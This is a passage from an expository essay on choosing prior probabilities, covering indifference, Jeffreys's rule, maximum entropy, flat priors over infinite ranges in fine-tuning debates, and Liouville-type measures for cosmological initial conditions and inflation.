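Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, replies that the exact weights do not matter. As long as they treat regions of equal size alike, the average is always the flat distribution. However, he proves that indifference cannot determine which regions have equal size. For example, no distribution for a parameter between 0 and 2 stays the same both when we swap pieces of equal length and when we stretch some pieces and squeeze others. The swaps alone force the distribution to be flat, with half of the probability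 between 0 and 1. If we then squeeze the interval from 0 to 1 into the space between 0 and 0.5 and stretch the rest to fill the gap, half of the probability lies below 0.5, where a flat distribution has only a quarter.

Sassoli de Bianchi concludes that the measure has to come from a physical model of whatever we randomize. If we model a straw as a straight line thrown onto a plane, the symmetries of the plane fix the measure. We have no comparable model for a constant of nature unless a deeper theory provides one.

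### Jeffreys's rule

In 1946 Jeffreys found a rule for priors that does not depend on which variable we use. It starts from the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of an experiment's data x changes when the parameter θ changes:

$$I(\theta)=E\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x|\theta)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2\right]$$

E is the average over the data the experiment could produce if θ were the true value. The prior density is proportional to √I(θ). In effect, a region of parameter space gets more probability if the experiment can distinguish more values within it.

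Now replace θ with some function of it, φ. The derivative picks up a factor of dθ/dφ, so

$$\sqrt{I(\varphi)}=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right|$$

This is how a probability density has to change when we relabel its points, so we can apply the rule to either variable and get the same distribution.

Suppose a physicist plans to count decays for a fixed time T, where the decay rate is again λ. The count n has a Poisson distribution, the standard one for independent random events, with an average of λT. The derivative of its log-probability with respect to λ is n/λ − T. The average square of this derivative is the Fisher information, T/λ, and the prior is proportional to its square root, 1/√λ. In terms of the average lifetime τ = 1/λ, the Fisher information is T/τ³ and the prior is proportional to τ^(−3/2), the same prior we get by converting 1/√λ directly.

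The physicist might instead plan to wait until a fixed number k of decays has occurred. The Fisher information is then k/λ², and the prior is proportional to 1/λ. If the rate must lie between 0.001 and 1 per hour, the prior probability that it is below 0.01 per hour is 7% under the fixed-time plan and 33% under the fixed-number plan.

The difference remains after the data are collected. Suppose one physicist plans to count for ten hours and sees three decays, while another plans to wait for three decays and sees the third at ten hours. The probabilities of their data differ only by a constant factor that doesn't depend on λ. Yet if we ignore the limits on λ's range, their posterior means for the rate are 0.35 and 0.30 per hour, respectively.

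A statistician who wants a standard procedure for a given experiment might accept this, but it is harder to accept as an account of what we should believe about nature, because a laboratory's plans don't affect the decay rate. The problem is worse for a constant such as α, which many kinds of experiment can measure. If an instrument's reading is proportional to α and has an error of constant size, Jeffreys's rule gives a prior that is flat in α. If the reading is instead proportional to α², the prior is flat in α². The rule gives the same prior whichever variable we write down, but only because the apparatus determines which variable has the flat prior.

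Jeffreys also proposed the rule for estimation problems, where precise data make the choice of prior nearly irrelevant. When we compare theories, the prior's dependence on the planned experiment is much harder to ignore.

Different rules can also define ignorance differently. Suppose Bayes's unknown event, whose chance x could be anything from 0 to 1, happens on the one occasion we look.

| Prior density for x | Origin | Probability that x is above one half, after one success |
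|---|---|---|
| Constant | Bayes | 75% |
| 1/√(x(1−x)) | Jeffreys's rule, for a fixed number of trials | 82% |
| 1/(x(1−x)) | Jaynes's symmetry argument | practically 100% |

Jaynes defends the last answer with the example of a jar of an unknown chemical. If one small sample dissolves in water, we conclude at once that the rest would too. He takes the flat prior to describe someone who has already seen one success and one failure, and so knows that both can happen. The distinction is sensible, but it means "I know nothing about x" can describe more than one state of knowledge. The philosopher John Norton goes further and denies that any probability distribution can represent ignorance.

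### Maximum entropy and reference priors

Jaynes's other proposal was to choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what we know. For a list of possibilities, he measured spread by the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

which is largest when all the probabilities are equal. Suppose we know only that a die's average score is 4.5, where a fair die would average 3.5. The distribution with the most entropy gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35%. Jaynes supports the rule with a counting argument. Of all the long sequences of throws with an average of 4.5, the overwhelming majority have frequencies very close to these.

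He did not think this guaranteed success. By 1900 a classical calculation of this type was giving the wrong heat capacities for real materials. Jaynes regards the mismatch as an early clue to quantum theory, because the calculation did not account for atoms having only certain energies. Physicists could learn from the failure because they could measure heat capacities. If maximum entropy gave a bad prior for α, no similar measurement would reveal the problem.

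A continuous parameter has no list of possibilities to count. Jaynes divided the range into discrete points and let their number grow, which leads to

$$H=-\int p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

Here m(x) is a measure that gives the density of the points in each part of the range. It makes the result independent of the choice of variable, but maximum entropy does not determine it. If all we know about a parameter is that it lies between 0.001 and 1, the entropy is largest when p(x) is proportional to m(x). The result is the flat prior if the points are equally spaced and the logarithmic prior if they are spaced at equal ratios. Jaynes recognized that m(x) had to be supplied separately and used transformation groups to choose it, so for continuous parameters maximum entropy has the same problems as transformation groups.

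Reference priors, which the statistician José-Miguel Bernardo introduced in 1979, maximize a different quantity. For each prior we can calculate how far we should expect an experiment's data to move us away from it. With p(θ|x) as the distribution after seeing data x, this expected gain in information is

$$\int p(x)\int p(\theta|x)\log\frac{p(\theta|x)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta\,dx$$

Roughly speaking, the reference prior maximizes this gain over many imagined repetitions of the experiment, so the data have as much influence as possible. With one parameter and a well-behaved experiment, it coincides with Jeffreys's prior, so it too depends on the planned experiment. With several parameters, the statistician must also rank them by importance, and different rankings can give different priors. A prior that lets us learn as much as possible is useful for reporting measurements, but we have no reason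 to expect α to be in a particular range just because an experiment would teach us a lot about that range.

### Doing without a unique prior

Subjective Bayesians think the search for a correct prior is a mistake. Pettigrew (2017), in *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, distinguishes radical from moderate versions of this view. Radical subjectivists ask only that credences obey the rules of probability. Moderates add the Principal Principle, on which someone who knows the chance of an event should normally set their credence equal to it. Objective Bayesians also accept the principle of indifference. We know of no chances for the value of a constant of nature, so the Principal Principle does not determine a moderate's prior, and two reasonable people may start from different priors.

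In 2015 Hawthorne, Landes, Wallmann and Williamson argued that moderates cannot stop there, because the Principal Principle already implies a form of indifference. Their proof assumes that if we know the chance of an event, learning that it and an unrelated event either both happened or both didn't should not change our credence in it. Pettigrew shows this is false. Suppose a coin is fair and the unrelated event has a chance of 0.9. Learning that the coin landed heads and the other event happened, or that neither did, raises the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. With a fair coin, the assumption holds only if the other event also has a chance of 0.5, which is close to what the proof was meant to establish.

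Jaynes rejected the subjective view. He thought that two people with the same information must assign the same prior, and that personal opinions about probability belonged to psychology, not applied statistics. His demand is attractive, but meeting it requires a method that turns any body of information into one prior. In *Ignorance priors and transformation groups*, a chapter of his posthumous textbook, he calls this "the as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

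Subjectivists have a better answer to the worry that any prior is allowed. They argue that evidence will bring people with different priors into agreement, so the choice of prior matters only for a while. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people agree on which outcomes have probability zero, each should be certain that their forecasts will converge as they see more and more of the same data.

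The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited data, which may never be available for theories that are hard to test. It also guarantees agreement about forecasts, but not about theories. If two theories predict the same results for every experiment we can perform, their Bayes factor stays at 1 and the original disagreement about them remains.

Even relevant data can push people further apart before bringing them together. The imaginary theory described earlier predicted new particles between 0.1 and 100 TeV. After a search excluded everything below 3 TeV, physicists with flat and logarithmic priors had credences of 49% and 34% in it. If better experiments find nothing below 10 TeV, the credences fall to 47% and 25%, widening the gap from 15 to 22 percentage points. If they find nothing below 50 TeV, the credences fall to 33% and 9%. The physicists come close to agreement only when experiments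 find the particles or exclude almost the whole range. If nothing is found below 10 TeV and no affordable collider can search beyond that, the gap stays at 22 points.

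## What if a parameter has no largest possible value?

The flat priors so far covered finite ranges, such as 0 to 1. But a theory's equations often set no upper limit on a parameter. Newton's law of gravity, for example, works with any positive value of G, the constant that sets gravity's strength. Someone who wants to treat all positive values alike then has a problem, because no flat prior can cover an infinite range.

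### Why a flat prior needs a finite range

Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, gives a short proof. Suppose a constant K can be any positive number, and intervals of equal length have equal probability. Let p be the probability that K lies between 0 and 1. The intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on must also have probability p. Together they cover all the positive numbers without overlapping, so

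$$P(K>0)=p+p+p+\dots$$

A uniform prior gives the same probability, p, to every interval of a given length. If a parameter has no largest possible value, its range can be divided into infinitely many such intervals, and their probabilities have to add up to 1. But the sum is infinite if p is greater than 0, however small, and 0 if p is 0.

The proof relies on countable additivity, one of the standard axioms of probability that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933. Under this axiom, when mutually exclusive possibilities can be put in a list (first, second, third and so on), even an endless one, the probability that one of them is true is the sum of their separate probabilities.

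A logarithmic prior has the same problem at both ends of the range, because there are infinitely many factors of ten above 1 and infinitely many between 0 and 1. It therefore needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

Some priors that are not flat do work on an infinite range. *Sometimes size does not matter* (Díaz-Pachón, Hössjer and Marks, 2022) gives the example of an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, for which the probability that K exceeds k is e^(−k). The total probability is 1, but the interval from 0 to 1 gets 63% of it, while the equally long interval from 1 to 2 gets 23%.

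### The coarse-tuning objection

Philosophers took up this problem because of the claim that the universe is fine-tuned for life. Since the 1970s, physicists have calculated that seemingly small changes to some constants would have left the universe without stars, atoms or any other complex structure. Some people conclude that a life-permitting universe is very improbable, and use this to argue for a designer or for a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with different constants. The objection below is to the claim of improbability, so it affects both arguments.

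One of the constants is v, the strength of the Higgs field in empty space. The masses of particles such as the electron are proportional to it. Barnes reports that for life to be possible, v has to lie between about 0.78 × 10⁻¹⁷ and 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ of the Planck mass, which is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kg. Below that range, the proton and electron in a hydrogen atom would turn into a neutron and a neutrino, and above it, protons and neutrons would not bind into nuclei. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, the physicist Fred Adams thinks that a considerable range of parameter values would have allowed life.

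In *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001) deny that a narrow life-permitting range implies a low probability. Pruss illustrates their objection with a constant K that must lie between 8.0 and 20.2 for life to exist. If K had to be below 1,000,000, a flat prior would give the life-permitting range a probability of 12.2/1,000,000, or about 0.001%. If K has no upper limit, there is no flat prior, so the probability can't be calculated this way.

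We could approximate an infinite range by putting a flat prior on K from 0 to L and letting L grow without limit. The probability of the life-permitting range is then 12.2/L, which shrinks towards 0. But the probability would also shrink towards 0 if life only needed K to be between one ten-billionth and ten billion, a requirement few people would find remarkable. The coarse-tuning objection is that if the narrow range is evidence for a designer or a multiverse, the enormous range would be equally good evidence.

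Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, add that Bayes' theorem can't be used if the evidence has a probability of exactly 0, because it would require dividing by zero. Considering only a finite range of values would avoid this, but they think any such range would be hand-picked. They write that "the choice of the class in question needs to be fine tuned", since the range must be finite but large enough to make the life-permitting range look small.

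### Accepting the coarse-tuning argument

Pruss accepts the conclusion that was meant to be absurd. If K had to be below 1,000, it would have a 1.22% probability of falling between 8.0 and 20.2. Raising the limit lowers this probability, so removing the limit should not increase it. The same reasoning applies to any finite range, however wide. If every positive number were equally likely, we should be surprised to find K below ten billion.

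He supports this with a bet. An explosion will happen somewhere in an infinite universe, with no place more likely than another. You win a dollar if it happens more than a thousand miles from Earth and lose a hundred dollars if it happens closer. Before you decide, someone will tell you whether it will happen within 10¹⁰⁰ miles of Earth. If it will, an ordinary probability calculation favours the bet, and if it won't, you are certain to win. You would accept in either case, so you may as well accept without waiting to be told. The same reasoning applies however large the possible loss is, which suggests that your credence in an explosion within a thousand miles should be lower than any positive number.

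To represent such credences, Pruss replaces countable additivity with finite additivity, which requires probabilities to add up only for a finite number of possibilities. Each interval of length 1 can then have probability 0 while the whole infinite range has probability 1. Similarly, an ordinary flat prior from 0 to 1 gives each exact number probability 0. Kolmogorov's axioms allow this because no list, even an infinite one, can contain all the numbers between 0 and 1. Pruss sees no reason why rational belief should depend on whether the possibilities can be listed.

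Using infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number, does not make the problem easier to solve. Suppose each interval of length 1 has an infinitesimal probability i, and keep countable additivity. The total is i + i + i and so on. If we divide the same range into intervals of length 2, the total is 2i + 2i + 2i and so on, which is twice as much. The philosopher Timothy McGrew pointed out that the total would have to equal twice itself, which is impossible unless it is 0.

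Finite additivity is consistent, but it gives bad results when we compare theories. Every measurement has limited precision and so picks out a finite interval. A theory with a flat prior over an infinite range gives every such result a probability of 0. If Barnes's imaginary theory T1 had no limits on its parameter, even the rough measurement of 0.45 ± 0.2 would have given an infinite Bayes factor in favour of T2. No physicist would reject a theory on such weak evidence. This is a good reason not to treat all positive numbers alike, though Pruss may be right about what follows from doing so.

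The answer can also depend on how the range grows. If a constant can take any real value, flat priors from −L to L always give a probability of 1/2 that it is positive, while flat priors from −L to 2L always give 2/3, even though both ranges eventually include every number as L increases. Barnes follows Jaynes in allowing infinite ranges only as the limit of a specified sequence of finite ones. This avoids contradictions but leaves the choice of sequence open.

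Pruss admits he cannot solve a further problem. We can rewrite any law that contains K in terms of C = e^(−K), which always lies between 0 and 1, so a flat prior for C is normalizable. With this prior, the narrow range from 8.0 to 20.2 has a probability of 0.03%, and the coarse range practically 100%. The coarse-tuning objection disappears, but only because we chose C. A flat prior for C is the same as an exponential prior for K with a mean of 1. With a mean of 10, the probability of the narrow range rises to 32%.

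Díaz-Pachón and colleagues consider a family of priors instead of choosing one. They calculate the highest probability that any prior in the family gives to the life-permitting range, and count the constant as finely tuned only if even that probability is low. If the family contains the exponential priors with every possible mean, the highest probability for the range from 8.0 to 20.2 is 33%, at a mean of about 13, so K is not finely tuned by this standard. The method distinguishes narrow ranges from wide ones without an upper limit on K, but they acknowledge that its result depends on the family of priors.

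### The Planck scale as an upper limit

Barnes thinks modern physics avoids infinite ranges in most of the cases that matter. He argues that a constant has no existence apart from its theory, so its range must come from the theory. The range of G on its own makes no sense, because we can give G any value by changing our units. We can choose units in which G, the speed of light and the quantum constant ħ all equal 1. By his count, this leaves only two basic parameters with units, v and the cosmological constant, which is the energy density of empty space.

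For these two, Barnes takes the Planck scale as the upper limit. In general relativity, any mass squeezed within a certain radius becomes a black hole, and this radius grows with the mass. In quantum mechanics, a particle has a typical size that shrinks as its mass grows. Above about the Planck mass, the black-hole radius exceeds the quantum size. Our theories then imply that a single particle is its own black hole, and no established theory describes such an object.

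With this limit, Barnes uses flat priors to calculate the probability that each of two parameters permits life. In units of the Planck mass squared, v² must be below about 10⁻³³, so the probability is about 10⁻³³. In units of the Planck density, a cosmological constant below −10⁻⁹⁰ would make the universe collapse within about a minute, and one above 10⁻¹¹⁰ would prevent any structure from forming. The life-permitting range is therefore about 10⁻⁹⁰ wide, and its probability is also about 10⁻⁹⁰. These ranges are generous, because Barnes excludes only universes that he thinks could not possibly contain life.

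Both numbers depend heavily on choices that the Planck scale does not determine. Using a flat prior for v instead of v² raises the first probability from 10⁻³³ to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Barnes prefers v² because quantum effects add terms to it that are about as large as the Planck mass squared. The second probability comes almost entirely from negative values of the cosmological constant. If only positive values were possible, this probability would fall from 10⁻⁹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹⁰.

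A logarithmic prior makes a much larger difference. It requires a smallest possible value, which the Planck scale does not provide. The life-permitting values of v span a factor of 4.2, or 0.63 orders of magnitude. If v can range from 10⁻²⁰ of the Planck mass to the Planck mass itself, the prior covers 20 orders of magnitude, and the probability of a life-permitting value is 0.63/20, or about 3%. The table shows the results for lower cut-offs, and includes the cosmological constant on the assumption that it must be positive.

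| Smallest value allowed, in Planck units | Life-permitting v | Life-permitting cosmological constant |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹²³ | 0.5% | 11% |
| 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.2% | 63% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.06% | 89% |

The observed cosmological constant is about 10⁻¹²³, so a cut-off much higher than the first one would exclude our universe. Lowering the cut-off adds only lifeless universes for v, but for the cosmological constant it adds only values below 10⁻¹¹⁰, which are small enough for structure to form. As the cut-off approaches zero, the probability of a life-permitting v therefore approaches 0, while that of a life-permitting cosmological constant approaches 1.

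Barnes would not accept the logarithmic prior here. He thinks quantum effects make the Planck scale the natural size for both constants, so even a flat prior gives small values more probability than they warrant. His tiny probabilities therefore depend on this view of what is natural as well as on the existence of an upper limit.

Colyvan and colleagues anticipated the idea that physics might limit a constant's range, and replied that we would still need an independent argument for the shape of the prior. Without one, they say, the fact that our universe permits life supports a prior concentrated on life-permitting values as much as it supports a designer. We cannot adopt such a prior for that reason, because we would be using the same evidence twice. But an unknown physical process that favours those values is a legitimate rival hypothesis and should have some credence.

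Parameters without units need a different treatment. Some are angles, which have a finite range. Others set particle masses. The electron's mass, for example, is one of these parameters multiplied by v/√2. That parameter would have to be about 10¹⁷ for the electron's mass to equal the Planck mass. A flat prior up to that limit would give values below 1 a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, although Barnes says physicists expect such parameters to be close to 1. He therefore relies on his other point, that nothing forces us to use a flat prior. Many priors that favour values near 1 can be normalized even on an infinite range. This answers the mathematical objection, but we still have to choose among those priors.

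### Impossible values or unreliable theories?

Barnes writes that "where the theory ceases to be coherent, the constant ceases to be possible". Elsewhere he makes the weaker claim that our theories "cannot be trusted" beyond the Planck scale. The argument about black holes supports only the weaker claim. It shows that general relativity and quantum mechanics together cannot reliably describe a particle heavier than the Planck mass, but a better theory might.

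Díaz-Pachón and colleagues object to Barnes's limits on similar grounds. Barnes uses the example of the Cavendish experiment, which measures gravity with weights on a suspended rod. If G were large enough, gravity would crush the rod, so assuming a working apparatus sets an upper limit on G. Díaz-Pachón and colleagues reply that a universe in which gravity crushes everything is possible, though lifeless, and so belongs in the calculation. This is a fair criticism of the example, but Barnes's case for the Planck scale does not depend on the example. He calls it almost cheating and uses it mainly to show that the range of G depends on further physics.

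We can still make the Planck scale part of a theory's definition by taking the theory to apply only below that scale. The flat prior then gives the probability that v permits life, given that v lies below the Planck scale, but not how probable it was that v would lie there.

Collins (2009), in *The Teleological Argument*, explicitly bases the restriction on what we know, applying indifference only to the values for which we can work out whether life could exist. He calls these values the "epistemically illuminated" range. The philosopher John Leslie had defended a similar idea with the example of a bullet that hits a lone fly in a large empty area. The hit suggests a marksman, even if other areas have so many flies that any bullet there would hit one.

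Leslie's argument works only if we can ignore values of K outside the illuminated range. The probability that K permits life is the probability that it falls in that range, multiplied by the probability that it permits life given that it falls there. When we compare two hypotheses, we can leave out the first factor only if both give it the same value, and rival explanations of the constants need not do so. A hypothesis that spreads probability evenly over all positive values of K gives any finite illuminated range a probability of 0, which brings back the original problem.

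The illuminated range also grows as physicists learn to calculate more. The blog post *Robin Collins' restricted principle of indifference* (2011), inspired by the McGrews' criticisms, bases an objection on this. Suppose physicists can at first work out the consequences of values of K up to 1,000, and later up to 1,000,000, and none of the new values permits life. The probability of life falls from 1.22% to 0.00122%, although nobody has learned anything about how K got its value. As the range keeps growing, the probability approaches 0, and it would do so even if the life-permitting range were much wider.

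Collins could reply that a credence should change when our knowledge does, and that discovering more lifeless values is relevant. That is reasonable, but it makes his probability a poor guide to how surprising the constants are. A limit on what we can calculate need not be a limit in nature. For example, protons exist even though physicists' usual method of successive approximations fails for the strong force at low energies, where the force is too strong for the method to work.

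### Would the objection make theories untestable?

Barnes's most general reply is that the objection proves too much. If a theory has no normalizable prior for its parameters, we cannot calculate its marginal likelihood for any data, whether or not the data concern life. He concludes that such a theory is untestable. Since physicists do test theories with free parameters, he thinks there must be some acceptable way to choose a prior.

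He is right that the problem is not specific to life, but he overstates how much depends on solving it. Suppose we start with a flat prior for K over all positive numbers, and an experiment gives 12.4 ± 0.1. The prior's constant height cancels, as in other cases of estimation, leaving a bell-shaped distribution around 12.4. The theory now predicts, with 95% probability, that a second experiment of the same precision will give a result between about 12.1 and 12.7. If it gives 15 instead, the theory or one of the experiments is wrong. Physicists can therefore test a theory without saying how probable the first result was.

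The infinite range is a problem only when we need the probability of that first result, for instance to compare the theory with a rival that fixes K at 12.4. The problem doesn't arise if the rival shares the flat prior for K, because the Bayes factor can then converge to a definite value as the upper limit L grows.

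## Do a theory's own equations supply a measure?

A theory leaves open its initial conditions, the values that describe a system's starting state, as well as its constants. To predict a thrown ball's path with Newton's laws, for example, we need its starting position and velocity. A theory of the whole universe also needs initial conditions, such as how fast space was expanding at some early time and how evenly matter filled it. We can ask for a prior over initial conditions just as we can for a constant. Initial conditions have one advantage here, because the equations of motion single out a natural way to measure volume in the space of possible states.

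### Liouville's measure

Classical mechanics describes a system's state by its positions and momenta, where momentum is mass times velocity. The space of all possible states is called phase space, and Liouville's measure is ordinary volume in it. A particle on a line has one position q and one momentum p, so its phase space is a plane and Liouville's measure is area. In a gas of n molecules, each molecule has three position coordinates and three momentum components, so the gas's phase space has 6n dimensions.

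A region of phase space is a set of possible states, each of which changes as the equations require. The region changes shape as it moves, but by Liouville's theorem its volume stays the same. For example, free particles of mass 1 with positions between 0 and 1 and momenta between 1 and 2 occupy a square of area 1. After 10 seconds their positions range from 10 to 21. But the faster particles are now ahead of the slower ones, so at any one position the momenta differ by at most 0.1. The square has become a long, thin parallelogram, and its area is still 1.

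Liouville's measure also survives a change of variable, which flat priors over a constant do not. If we describe the particle by Q = q² instead of q, the equations keep their standard form only if we also replace p with P = p/(2q). Then

$$dQ\,dP = (2q\,dq)\left(\frac{dp}{2q}\right) = dq\,dp$$

and the stretching of one variable cancels the squeezing of the other. We can't use this method for α, because a constant doesn't move and so has no momentum to pair with it.

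### Why the volume works for a gas

In a box with 100 gas molecules, the states with all of them in the left half make up 1/2¹⁰⁰ of the phase-space volume, about 10⁻³⁰. If we treat this share as a probability, we should never expect to see all the molecules there, and we never do.

Carroll and Tam (2010), in *Unitary Evolution and Cosmological Fine-Tuning*, describe the step from volume to probability as essentially the principle of indifference. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, disagree, because "nothing can be derived from ignorance". They say the step works for a gas because of how the gas moves. If a system's motion eventually takes it through all the states with its energy, the share of time it spends in a region equals that region's share of the volume. A real gas would need far too long to visit every state, but its molecules soon collide many times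 and cross the box, and after that its behavior effectively no longer depends on how it started.

So a gas has dynamics that select its state, and we can check the resulting probabilities by observing it repeatedly. The probabilities are wrong when the dynamics have not had time to spread the molecules out. If we confine the 100 molecules to the left half with a partition, remove it and look immediately, we find them all still there, although the probability calculated from volume is 10⁻³⁰.

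Schiffrin and Wald think that using Liouville's measure as a probability for the whole universe needs a different justification from the one that works for a gas. The universe's largest irregularities take about as long to change as the universe has existed, and the expansion of space alters the conditions under which they change. Gravity also keeps pulling matter into tighter clumps instead of letting it settle.

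### The flatness problem and inflation

Cosmologists wanted such a probability because of a puzzle about the shape of space. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, space as a whole can be curved, so that the angles of a very large triangle add up to more or less than 180°. Observations show that our space is flat or very nearly so. (Flat space has nothing to do with flat priors.) The usual measure of curvature is

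$$\Omega_k=-\frac{k}{a^2H^2}$$

where a is the scale factor, which describes the size of the universe, H is its rate of expansion, and k is 0 for flat space and 1 or −1 for the two kinds of curved space.

In a universe full of matter and radiation, any curvature becomes more important over time. If Ω_k is within 0.01 of zero today, it must have been within roughly 10⁻¹⁷ of zero when the universe was one second old. Someone who spreads credence evenly over values from −1 to 1 at that time gives that narrow range a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The apparent improbability of such a flat start is the flatness problem. The extreme uniformity of the early universe raises a similar puzzle.

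Inflation is a proposed burst of accelerating expansion in the very early universe, driven by the energy of a slowly changing field. Cosmologists measure it in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by about 2.7. Sixty e-folds, a typical minimum for solving the puzzles, stretch space by a factor of 10²⁶ and reduce Ω_k by a factor of about 10⁵².

*The implementation, interpretation, and justification of likelihoods in cosmology* (McCoy 2017) divides the case that inflation explains the universe's flatness and uniformity into three steps. Flat and uniform universes must be improbable without inflation, inflation must usually produce them, and inflation must not itself be improbable. Each step requires a way to judge which possible universes are probable.

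### The Gibbons–Hawking–Stewart measure

In 1987 Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart proposed deriving a measure from general relativity itself. Its equations can take the same form as those of classical mechanics, so they too define a Liouville volume. *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, by Gibbons and Turok, lists three requirements the 1987 paper placed on a measure. It should never be negative, it should not depend on the choice of time or other variables, and it should respect the symmetries of the equations without outside additions such as a limit at the Planck scale.

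The three physicists considered simple universes that are the same at every place and in every direction and contain a single field φ. Such a universe has two positions, a and φ, and two momenta. One of Einstein's equations ties these four numbers together, which leaves three. Many of the remaining states are the same universe at different times, so to count each history once we look at all of them when the expansion rate has some chosen value H. This leaves two numbers. For flat space and the simplest kind of field, with mass m, the measure is

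$$d\mu\propto a^2\sqrt{6H^2-m^2\varphi^2}\;da\,d\varphi$$

in units based on the Planck scale. By Liouville's theorem, a given set of histories has the same volume whichever H we choose.

The field can only take values between −√6 H/m and √6 H/m, but the scale factor a has no upper limit, so the total volume is infinite and the measure can't be normalized. We can still give a property a probability of 0 if the histories with it have a finite volume, or 1 if the histories without it have a finite volume. But Hawking and Don Page found in 1988 that universes with inflation and universes without it both typically have infinite volume. The ratio of the two volumes is then undefined, and we need a further rule to define it.

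### How probable is inflation?

A simple rule is to count only universes up to some maximum size, work out what share of them inflate, and then let the maximum grow. This gives a definite answer, but one that depends on when we apply the size limit.

Carroll and Tam in effect applied the measure early, when the expansion rate was near the Planck scale. With a realistic mass, the field could then have any value between about -470,000 and 470,000, and only values in a range about 30 wide fail to give sixty e-folds. The probability of enough inflation is therefore 0.99996. This probability depends on the type of field, and they got 0.171 for a different type.

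Gibbons and Turok treated all universes too flat to tell apart by observation as a single universe, which in practice limits their size. They applied this limit at the end of inflation and found that the probability of N e-folds is about e^(−3N), or roughly 10⁻⁷⁸ for 60 e-folds.

The two calculations use the same measure, and Schiffrin and Wald trace the disagreement to the growth of inflating universes. Suppose half of the universes of every early size will inflate and end up ten times larger than the rest. If we apply the size limit early, half of the universes we count will inflate. If we apply it late, we count an inflating universe only if its early size was below a tenth of the limit for the others. Because the measure contains a², the total weight of universes up to a given size grows as the cube of that size, so the inflating ones have a thousandth of the weight of the others. With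 N e-folds instead of a factor of ten, their relative weight is e^(−3N).

Gibbons and Turok acknowledge that an early enough limit would reverse their result. They defend the late limit by arguing that the early result depends strongly on where the limit lies, and that there is little reason to decide which universes are distinguishable at the Planck time rather than today. Carroll and Tam object that inflation makes universes flat, so a rule that discards the flattest ones is biased against inflation. Both sides give sensible reasons, but none comes from the measure. Liouville's theorem guarantees that a set of histories keeps its volume, but it doesn't determine which finite set to count.

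Another early estimate also favoured inflation. In 2002 Lev Kofman, Andrei Linde and Viatcheslav Mukhanov argued that all but about one in a million universes starting at the Planck density would inflate. They spread probability evenly over the ways of dividing the field's energy between kinetic and potential energy. Gibbons and Turok reply that this leaves out the growth in the scale factor a, so the answer would depend on the density at which one spreads the probability evenly.

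### Does the measure favour flat universes?

Under the same measure, almost all universes are nearly flat, which is a surprising answer to the flatness problem. Carroll and Tam rewrote the measure in terms of curvature and found that for small Ω_k the density is proportional to |Ω_k|^(−5/2). Universes with |Ω_k| between 0.001 and 0.01 then have about 32 times the volume of those between 0.01 and 0.1. A prior uniform in Ω_k would give the first range only a tenth of the weight of the second. The volume grows without limit as Ω_k approaches zero, so universes more curved than any fixed nonzero amount make up a vanishing share of the total.

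They conclude that almost all universes are flat and that the flatness problem, as usually understood, comes from informally assuming a uniform prior. This result also holds for a universe that contains only radiation, so inflation is not responsible for it.

McCoy objects that exactly flat universes and both kinds of curved universe each have infinite volume, so the measure doesn't determine which is more probable. Saying that most universes are nearly flat requires a standard for "nearly", which the theory doesn't provide. He compares this to saying that most positive numbers are large. Most of them are larger than whatever number we pick, but that doesn't give us a natural standard of largeness.

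The missing standard seems less serious than he suggests, since every standard gives the same result at a given expansion rate. A worse problem is that the measure gives infinitely more weight to huge universes, which look flat, than to all smaller ones. Like a uniform prior with no upper limit, it would therefore assign probability 0 to an ordinary result, such as a measured Ω_k of 0.001 ± 0.0001.

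Carroll and Tam's criticism of the flat prior on Ω_k is more convincing than their replacement for it. Nothing in general relativity supports that prior, and the one measure the equations provide has a completely different shape. The probability of 10⁻¹⁷ therefore needs another justification.

### Universes that are not uniform

All these calculations assume perfectly uniform universes, but ours contains galaxies and empty space. To describe a slightly uneven universe, physicists add ripples of many wavelengths to a uniform one. Carroll and Tam found that, in suitable variables, Liouville's measure for each ripple is flat in amplitude and momentum. Unlike the measure for curvature, it isn't concentrated near zero, so they regard the smoothness of the early universe as a real case of fine-tuning.

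They then estimated what share of universes that look realistic at a later time could have begun with inflation. They counted a universe as realistic if every ripple was smaller than one part in 100,000 when matter and radiation had equal densities, roughly 50,000 years after the Big Bang. For inflation to have occurred, the ripples must also have been small when it ended. But some ripples fade as space expands, and most of the volume belongs to ripples that were once enormous and had faded below the limit by the time of equal densities. For each ripple, only about 10⁻⁶⁶ of the volume satisfies both conditions. With a million ripples, the share of histories that could have included inflation is about 10^(−66,000,000).

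The number of ripples to include is a choice, because a continuous field can have ripples of any wavelength and a complete description needs infinitely many numbers. Curiel (2015), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, cites a theorem that in such infinite-dimensional spaces, the only measure that gives small regions finite volumes and keeps volumes the same when regions are shifted gives every region a volume of zero. Roughly speaking, a ball in infinitely many dimensions has room for infinitely many smaller balls of equal size that don't overlap. If each of these has a positive volume, the large ball has an infinite one. A flat prior fails on an infinite line for much the same reason, but here the problem arises even inside a finite region.

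Physicists avoid the theorem by ignoring ripples below some wavelength, but both ways of setting that limit cause problems in an expanding universe. If the limit is a fixed length, such as the Planck length, the number of ripples included grows as space stretches, and Liouville's theorem no longer applies. If the limit stretches with space, ripples that matter today may once have been shorter than the Planck length, where physicists don't trust the theory.

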